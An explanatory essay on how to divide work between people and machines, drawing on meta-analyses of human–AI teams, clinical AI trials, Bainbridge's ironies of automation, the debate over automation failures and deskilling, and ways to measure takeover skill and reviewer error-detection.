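The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important one for the grower, because level 6 is the lowest level at which the watering goes ahead when the grower is away from the screen.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to examine how each level of automation would affect people's performance, and to consider reliability, operating cost and safety. This gives an upper and a lower limit on automation for each stage, and the designer can choose a level between them.

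A designer could instead apply the rule to each stage. If sensors measure moisture better than the grower's thumb does, sensors should gather the information. If the software also predicts better but the grower decides better, the software will only advise the grower, who may ignore the advice or follow it blindly. The grower's old decision-making score was measured without that advice, so it may no longer apply.

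### Pairs against the better of the two

In most experiments on people working with AI, the machine advises and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary.

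The pairs usually did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, person or machine, working alone, so on average they did not achieve complementary performance.

| Pairs compared with | Cases included | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people and AI | People were better alone | +0.46 |
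| The better of people and AI | AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The better of people and AI | Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of people and AI | Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally between people and AI because it combines parts that need insight with routine parts that AI can fill in.

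These experiments support the first half of the rule fairly well, but they count against "otherwise do not." When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse on average, which supports automating the task. When people were better alone, following the rule would mean leaving the task to them, but on average they did better still with the weaker machine's advice.

One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly because it used the same design for different tasks. Participants classified pictures of birds in one task and tried to spot fake hotel reviews in another. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

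| | Birds | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 81% | 55% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI advice | 90% | 69% |
| Highest possible score for a pair, if their errors are independent | 95% | 88% |

The last row shows what a pair would score if it chose the right answer whenever either member had it. In both tasks, a pair could have scored much higher than its better member alone, but the hotel pairs scored no higher. If errors were independent, exactly one member would have been right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. The participants' score implies that they chose the right answer in 60% of those cases, while always following the AI would have been right in 69%. By the same calculation, the bird participants chose the right answer in 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

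Malone's explanation for this, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. He and his colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It fits both tasks, but another possible explanation is that people found the AI's mistakes easier to spot in pictures than in reviews.

In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and they showed a small gain of 0.22 that could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or a machine can't do alone, where a pair might be most useful.

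### The later evidence

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes, and almost none of the papers had been in the earlier analysis.

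Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). When the researchers removed experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to 0.20. Part of the loss may be a statistical artefact. If people and AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment has probably been a little lucky, and the pair then has to beat an inflated score.

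Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether a designer should have used the AI by itself. The studies also had to appear in peer-reviewed publications, which takes time, so many tested models that are now old. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, more pairings will fall into the group that did worst in 2024.

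Pairs did better when people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different parts of the task. This was true whether the pairs were compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. People also gained more from AI when it explained its answers. Neither factor had made a significant difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test, since experiments that divide the labour may also differ in other ways, and the researchers examined many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons.

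### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine is a useful test because doctors, unlike the online workers in many experiments, are experts with much to contribute. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. The clinician and the AI each assessed the problem independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

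| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with traditional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both pairings clearly beat clinicians with traditional resources. Neither beat the AI alone, and the differences among the last three rows could be due to chance. The researchers had designed the system to make the AI a collaborator and not just a tool, so careless design probably doesn't explain why the pairings failed to beat the AI.

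Earlier trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions in medicine, summarises two, both led by Goh. In the first (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second (2025), doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

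Many other studies compare doctors who use AI with unaided doctors, but not with AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who used an AI assistant during simulated consultations included the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time, compared with 65% for doctors without it. This is good evidence that the assistant helps, and it would be enough for a clinic that has already ruled out letting AI diagnose alone, but it doesn't show that doctors with the assistant do better than the AI would by itself.

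Higher accuracy in a test may also make little difference to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI model in their records system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval around that estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The AI appeared safe. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement and made any improvement hard to detect.

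### Too much trust and too little

A person with an AI adviser can follow its advice when it is wrong (overreliance) or ignore it when it is right (underuse). *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both. When 46 physicians answered medical questions with the help of an AI model, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. If a physician's own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time and did not switch in the other 36% of cases.

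Citations that supported the AI's answer made a large difference to how physicians reacted.

| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician is wrong, AI is right: physician adopts the AI's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician is right, AI is wrong: physician keeps their own answer | 92% | 35% |

If the citations caused all of this difference, they would correct the physician's error in 43 of every 100 cases where the AI was right and the physician was wrong, but cause an error in 57 of every 100 where the AI was wrong and the physician was right. Supporting citations would therefore improve the physicians' accuracy only if the AI was right in more than 57% of these disagreements. A good model may easily exceed that threshold, but with a weak model the same citations would do harm. The comparison does not isolate the effect of citations, because answers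 with good citations probably differ from the others in other ways too.

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians often distrust AI diagnoses because they can't see how the AI gathered its evidence, and that in high-risk cases they are unlikely to accept a conclusion without a clear justification. Wanting a justification is sensible, but one that persuades people doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

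### Why good advice can make decisions worse

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what an AI system could contribute from what people do with it. For common measures of error, such as the squared difference between an estimate and the truth, they prove that:

improvement from AI advice = value of the information the AI adds − penalty for using it badly

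The first term is the improvement that a perfect decision-maker would get from the advice, given everything the person already knows. The second term, the behavioural penalty, measures how far people's decisions are from the best possible ones. If the penalty is larger than the improvement, people would do better without the advice.

A mediocre AI system may add more information than an accurate one. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a rare disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one raises the alarm and the other's result is unknown, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%, which is probably too low to justify treatment. If both raise the alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%, so together they can find patients to treat.

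Independence matters because a doctor and an AI system that rely on the same X-ray will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. Amin and colleagues measure this with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It is zero if all of the AI's information is new to the person and one if none of it is.

People often treat overlapping information as independent, a habit known as correlation neglect. In a simplified version of the model, an estate agent has 12 clues to the value of a house, such as its size and the price of the house next door. An estimate from one clue has an average squared error of 100, and averaging n independent clues reduces this to 100/n. An AI system also has some clues, and the agent already knows three-quarters of them. The agent combines the two estimates, weighting each by the number of clues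 behind it, but doesn't realise that some clues are shared and so counts those twice.

| Clues the AI has | Clues they share | Agent alone | AI alone | Agent with AI, counting shared clues twice | Agent with AI, counting each clue once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 12 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

As the AI improves, the best arrangement changes from the agent alone, to the agent and AI together, to the AI alone. The weakest system makes the agent's estimates worse, even though it has information the agent lacks. With the middle system, the two together do better than either alone, despite the double counting. The strongest system should estimate alone, because it has all the agent's clues and the agent only distorts its answer.

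Amin and colleagues find this sequence when overlap is moderate. When overlap is low, the advice helps from the start. When it is very high, the pair is never the best choice, and a designer should go straight from the person to the machine. In all three cases, a capable enough AI does better alone unless people get better at using its advice. In the model, the penalty is the only reason pairs fall behind.

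This helps explain the medical trials. A clinician and an AI system working on the same diagnostic problem have much the same information, so the clinician has little to add. In a real consultation, the clinician can also notice that a patient is limping or seems frightened, which lowers the overlap and gives the pair a better chance. Giving the AI a camera or another sensor could raise the overlap again.

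Correlation neglect is only one way to misuse advice. The participants who checked statements for Agarwal and colleagues made the opposite mistake by giving their own judgement too much weight and the AI's too little. A designer who wants to reduce the penalty has to find out which mistake people are making, because a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### Sharing a tool with a robot

Pairing works differently in physical tasks, where the person and the machine act at the same time and neither can simply overrule the other. In the grinding experiment by Mol and colleagues, having the person position the tool while the robot pressed it did far less damage than the reverse, but it was no faster or more accurate than working by hand.

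The two mixed arrangements took about the same time, probably for different reasons. When the person positioned the tool, they lost time by taking an imperfect path over the surface. When the robot positioned it, the person pressed unevenly, so the robot had to go back over missed spots.

Participants also rated all four arrangements, and their ratings separate them much more clearly than the times do.

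| Who positions the tool | Who presses | Usefulness of the arrangement (−2 to 2) | Participant's sense of autonomy (1 to 21) | Participant's engagement (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 0.18 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Person | Robot | 1.04 | 18.5 | 16 |
| Robot | Person | −0.01 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Robot | Robot | 0.66 | 4.5 | 12 |

Participants' autonomy scores fell by two points when the robot controlled the force and by fourteen when it controlled the position. Mol and colleagues suggest that the person who positions the tool decides where the work happens, while the person who presses only adjusts how hard. A participant who pressed while the robot steered had to react to where the robot moved the tool. Participants also found this arrangement the most frustrating, and it was the only way of sharing the task that they liked no better than working by hand.

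The robot working alone came second for usefulness, although participants felt they had little control. They had an easy job, watching for errors that the researchers had built into the robot's path and pressing a button to stop them. Many might like this arrangement less after a month. The participants were mostly men, did only five trials of each arrangement, and rated their autonomy and engagement on a new questionnaire that nobody has fully validated.

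Average damage also doesn't show how much participants differed. Half of them did no damage by hand, but the worst quarter each did more than 11,866 points. With the robot in full control, the worst quarter started at 8,156 points, even with the built-in errors. A factory would therefore get less damage by hand if it could select its best workers, but might prefer the robot if it had to use everybody.

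### Adding pairs to the comparison

The rule needs only a small change to cover hybrid work. The designer measures the person, the machine and each feasible pairing as they would actually work, then chooses the best. The rule still gives a definite, testable answer, as de Winter and Dodou demand. It also takes account of Hancock's point, because the designer measures each pairing directly instead of guessing its score from those of its members.

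In the clinicians' trial, the original rule compares the clinicians' 75% with the AI's 90% and assigns diagnosis to the AI. The amended rule gives the same answer, but it also shows that the AI's lead over the better pairing is small enough to be due to chance. A pairing costs more because the clinic pays for both the software and the clinician's time, so a tie is a reason to use the AI alone. If the law requires a clinician to decide, the clinic should choose a pairing, which is still clearly better than a clinician working without AI.

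If each of the four stages can go to a person or a machine, there are 16 possible arrangements. With ten levels of automation at each stage, there are 10,000, which is too many to test. Mackeprang and colleagues, working on software that extracts information from written ideas, suggest a way to find a few worth testing. They first look for the point where the aims of the system and its users conflict. In their case, the system needed accurate results and the users wanted little work. They then set out the steps of the task around that point without favouring either side, choose measures for both aims, and define several arrangements to try. They warn that listing too many steps produces too many arrangements, while listing too few can hide good ones.

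Existing evidence can shorten the list further. If the machine is clearly better alone, having a person review every decision is unlikely to help, and dividing the task into separate parts is more promising. If people are better alone, even a fairly weak machine adviser is worth testing. If the person and the machine rely on the same information, pairing them adds little. The designer should always test the person alone and the machine alone as well, because, as Vaccaro told MIT Sloan, organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have.

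A test of a pairing needs the staff and conditions of the real job, and advice that is wrong as often as it will be in practice. Having some of the staff record an answer before they see the machine's lets the designer count how often they reject good advice and accept bad advice. If they mostly reject good advice, showing them better evidence for it may help. If they accept too much bad advice, the designer can try having them think the case through before the advice appears, though the order made no clear difference in the clinicians' trial.

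A person and a machine that share a task need to be tested together again even after the machine improves. Amin and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and others showing that an update can make an AI system more accurate but its team less accurate, because people start to rely on the system too much.

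## How automation changes the human job that remains

People who rely on a machine for long enough may lose the ability to do the task themselves. The rule compares the machine with people who still do the whole job every day. Once the machine does most of the work, those people watch it, check its results and occasionally step in. If they do this badly, the people and the machine together can make more errors than the people made before, even though the machine did better in a fair test.

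### The warnings of 1951

Fitts and colleagues raised this problem in the same chapter as their list. They doubted that controllers could monitor automatic equipment and take over when it failed, as one of their four possible futures required. People with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. An alarm might get the controller's attention, but a controller who had not been following the traffic could not make intelligent decisions about it, because that requires understanding where the aircraft are now and where they were shortly before.

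They therefore proposed that "machines should monitor humans". Railways already did something similar, using people to keep the trains moving and relying mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. In air traffic control, checking equipment would prevent controllers from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The controllers would stay active, which would keep them alert and in practice.

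Fitts and colleagues hypothesized that people are poor at monitoring. They acknowledged that people already monitored electrical substations, and wanted researchers to survey power plants and military lookout posts to see how well such arrangements worked. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the study, expected some readers to disagree.

They also worried that a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may become worse at landing by hand. New equipment can also stop people from learning a job. Most control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, and assistants could not see what the controller was doing at them. The assistants could help less and learned little about controlling, which a designer who timed only the controllers would have missed. As a result, the authorities faced the prospect of opening special schools.

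### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, developed these concerns into a much fuller argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial processes and takes some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for any of them.

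The hardest of these duties is the takeover, when a person resumes control because the automation has failed or reached its limits. When moving a process to a new level, an experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice again. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own correction. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation.

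Operators also need to know how the process behaves and what state it is in. People remember best what they use often, and they retain little from classroom lessons without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have time to do this.

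Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of monitoring a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The automation may also compensate for a developing fault so well that operators see no sign of it until the fault is out of control.

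Bainbridge gave a more basic reason why people could be unable to check a computer's decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. And if a plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

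She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to the importance of skill to people's confidence and status. Switching to manual may even have helped the plant by keeping the operators in practice.

Several of these difficulties occurred together in the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco, which Sheridan (2014) describes in *Automation as alien*. The pilot wanted to descend faster but chose an autopilot mode that began a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which switched the automatic throttle to a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor an observer in the cockpit noticed the change. The crew tried to abandon the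 landing at 100 feet, but the aircraft hit the seawall.

The accident report blamed the crew's expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan accepts that more training could help, but suggests that such systems may have too many modes for a busy crew to track. He also warns that people can take much longer to regain control than designers expect.

### A better machine in a worse system

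A calculation shows how much takeovers can matter. Suppose 99% of cases are routine, and people make errors on 0.25% of these while a machine makes errors on 0.1%. The machine cannot handle the other 1%, so a person has to take over. People who do the whole job every day fail on 5% of these unusual cases. The table gives the results for 100,000 cases.

| Arrangement | Errors on 99,000 routine cases | Failures on 1,000 unusual cases | Total error rate |
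|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 248 | 50 | 0.30% |
| Machine does the routine cases, and people still fail on 5% of the others | 99 | 50 | 0.15% |
| Machine does the routine cases, and people now fail on 30% of the others | 99 | 300 | 0.40% |

Automation halves the error rate if people keep their skill, but raises it by about a third if they lose enough skill to fail on 30% of takeovers. The machine prevents about 149 routine errors, so the overall error rate stays the same if people fail on about 149 more unusual cases than before, for a total of 199 in 1,000, or about 20%.

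Improving the machine doesn't help much. Even if it made no errors on routine cases, the break-even point would rise only to about 30%. In the last row of the table, perfecting the machine would prevent 99 errors, while restoring people's old skill would prevent 250.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a failed takeover could destroy the plant. If a failed takeover does ten times as much harm as a routine error, the break-even failure rate falls to about 6.5%, and even a slight loss of skill outweighs the machine's advantage. Skill hardly matters, however, if the machine needs help rarely enough. If only one case in 1,000 required a takeover and all errors were equally harmful, automation would be better even if people failed at every takeover.

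Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If people did a tenth of the routine cases in the example, this would add about 15 errors per 100,000 cases, because the machine is better at them. The practice would be worthwhile if it prevented a rise of just 1.5 percentage points in the failure rate on takeovers. The rule would give all the routine cases to the machine, which could make the system as a whole perform worse.

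Bainbridge recommended simulators for operators who cannot practice on the real process. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

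Training can't help with failures that develop within a few seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to these, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

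A defender of the rule can include failed takeovers in the machine's score. This is the right correction, but a designer can't find the relevant failure rate by testing the current staff. They still do the job every day, so they will fail on about 5% of unusual cases. The failure rate reaches 30% only after the machine has been in use for some time.

### The dispute over failures

Researchers have tested whether more automation makes failures worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that it does. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over more stages of a task or does more within a stage. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation brings better results while it works and worse ones when it fails.

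A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. As automation increased, people generally performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do. But their situation awareness (their knowledge of what was happening in the system) got worse, and so did their performance when the automation failed.

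The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the rankings matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation with automation averaged 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure, which only nine of the experiments measured. These correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. A designer can't tell from them whether failed takeovers would rise from 5% to 6% or to 30%, and the decision in the example above depends on that difference.

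The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For experiments that made this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but it appears to come from only two experiments. The result is a reason to try keeping people involved in decisions if they may have to take over, but it is not strong evidence that this will work.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning question whether the results apply to experts at all. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another tested air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation had no effect on any of six measures, including performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that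 the findings may help with simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but doubt that anyone can use them to guide the design of a nuclear control room.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with varying degrees of automation. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

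Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this experiment never failed. The automation was a computer system that guided crews through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. The crews had to deal with a valve that didn't close, and they still had the computer's help in doing so. It would hardly be surprising if more help made them better at this, or at least no worse. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.

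They had doubts about the other measurements too. In the test of situation awareness, operators answered questions about how important various readings were, not about what the readings showed. An operator might know that a valve's position was crucial without knowing that the valve was open. With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect on performance. The operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, since they reported more "out of the loop" problems at higher degrees of automation.

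The reply is convincing about takeovers, because a crew that copes with a stuck valve while its software works may not cope when the software stops or gives bad instructions. But the experiment is still relevant to plants, where broken equipment is common and better software may help experts deal with it. The objections also don't change the fact that the original 18 experiments included few experts. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question how far the effect extends to complex work. Anyone running a control room who needs an answer will have to test its crews with the software switched off.

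### Colonoscopy after AI

Those experiments measured what happened when automation failed during a task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at how Polish doctors worked without AI after several months of using it to help find polyps. The study used records from four centres. The doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

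After the centres introduced the AI, they used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
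|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors had become less focused or less motivated when working without AI.

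The study's design leaves other explanations open. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Detection with AI was also lower than the original 28.4%, but it should have been higher if the AI helped and nothing else had changed. This suggests that lost skill was not the only cause and that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well, though the gap could be due to chance.

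Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark one. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would be just as bad for a patient examined without AI. The best check would be to compare these centres with similar ones that did not introduce AI during the same months. A larger before-and-after study would still not separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

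### The substitution myth

Some critics conclude from problems like these that designers should stop allocating functions altogether. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that lists of what people and machines do better rest on the false assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Sarter and others had named this assumption the substitution myth in 1997. Dekker and Woods say that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, and that a list of who does what can't capture these changes.

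Sidney Dekker later made the point more sharply, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote. He wrote that using a computer's strength "does not replace a human weakness" but creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Dekker and Woods therefore advise developers to stop asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines, and to ask instead "How do we make them get along together?" They want developers to design automation that works well with people as part of a team.

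Gavan Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up a concrete interest in function allocation. De Winter and Dodou, who report his reply, agree. They answer the charge of substitution as they answered Jordan, by pointing to the human abilities listed in the 1951 study. They add that the study had predicted lost skills, poor monitoring and difficult takeovers decades before its critics raised them, and they find it ironic that later writers presented these problems as new.

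They are right about the history, but their point is a better defense of the study than of the rule. Fitts and colleagues put their warnings alongside the list because the list didn't contain them. De Winter and Dodou's wording of the rule also omits the warnings. A designer who followed only that rule would automate the routine cases in the example above without asking how this would affect takeovers.

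Lintern points out that a programmer has to know what the software will do, even if everyone calls it a team player. Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual practice also divides the work, since it gives people some tasks that the machine does better. Dekker and Woods argue persuasively that a designer can't settle the division of work by comparing scores from the old job, but that doesn't mean the designer can avoid dividing it. The trial-and-error method of Pulliam and colleagues already meets part of the objection, because designers who use it divide the work again if a division leaves operators without a workable job.

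### From doing to checking

Software engineering is changing in this way now. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, as Infobae reported, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct the AI and review its work instead of writing code line by line.

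An engineer who contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would contribute 4,500 at 45 times that rate, and a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to read them. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, but engineers can't check that much code as closely as they once checked their own. They have to rely on automated tests or other AI systems, or choose which parts to read. The engineers who review code now learned to judge it largely by writing it, much as the operators in Bainbridge's automated plants had learned by controlling the process manually.

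AI is also changing the work that remains for scientists. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

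These are scientists' own estimates. A laboratory that measured only the time AI saved in producing ideas would overestimate the gain. If it can test ten hypotheses a month, raising the supply from 12 to 30 doesn't increase the number it tests. The longer list may still lead to better results if someone has time to pick the best ten.

Checking the machine can even do more harm than good. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made a system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work.

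### What to measure before and after

A designer can discover these changes only by measuring people's work before the machine is introduced and again once they are used to it. Four measurements detect most of the problems.

| Measurement | Before automating | After automating |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover success | How often people handle unusual cases correctly while doing the whole job | How often they handle similar cases when the machine hands over without warning |
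| Practice | How many cases of each kind each person does by hand | How many they still do, and how long ago they last did one |
| Workload | How busy people are at ordinary and peak times | The same, and how busy they are just after a takeover |
| Detection of machine errors | How many known errors people find in samples of the machine's work | How many they find after months of mostly correct work |

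Takeover tests should come as a surprise, because people who expect a failure will be watching for it. Not many tests are needed. In the earlier example, automation stops being worthwhile when people fail on about 20% of takeovers. If staff succeed in 14 surprise tests out of 14, the designer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 20%. If they fail once, the same confidence requires 22 tests in total. A plant where a failed takeover is much more harmful than a routine error needs a lower limit and many more tests.

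Records of who has recently done the work by hand can help to explain the results. If those people succeed more often than the others, more practice may help. Randomly assigning some staff to continue manual work would be a better test, because otherwise the keenest people may volunteer for it. This group's results would also show whether performance had changed for reasons unrelated to the machine. The colonoscopy study lacked this comparison.

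Average workload can be misleading because staff may have less to do for most of the day and far too much for ten minutes after the machine fails. The designer can measure workload by timing their responses, asking them how demanding the work was, or seeing how well they keep up with a second task. Measurements from the minutes after staff take over matter most, because overloaded staff will probably make more mistakes.

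A manager can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in samples of the machine's finished work and counting how many they find. If they find 12 of 20 planted errors, they catch about 60%. If they also find 30 real errors in the same work, there were probably about 50, and 20 got through. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The manager should therefore tell reviewers that some samples contain planted errors, without saying which, and remove those errors before anyone uses the work.

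The designer should repeat these tests after a few months, and again when people who never did the job by hand join the staff. If takeover failures approach the break-even rate, people need more practice, even if that means giving them back some cases that the machine handles better.
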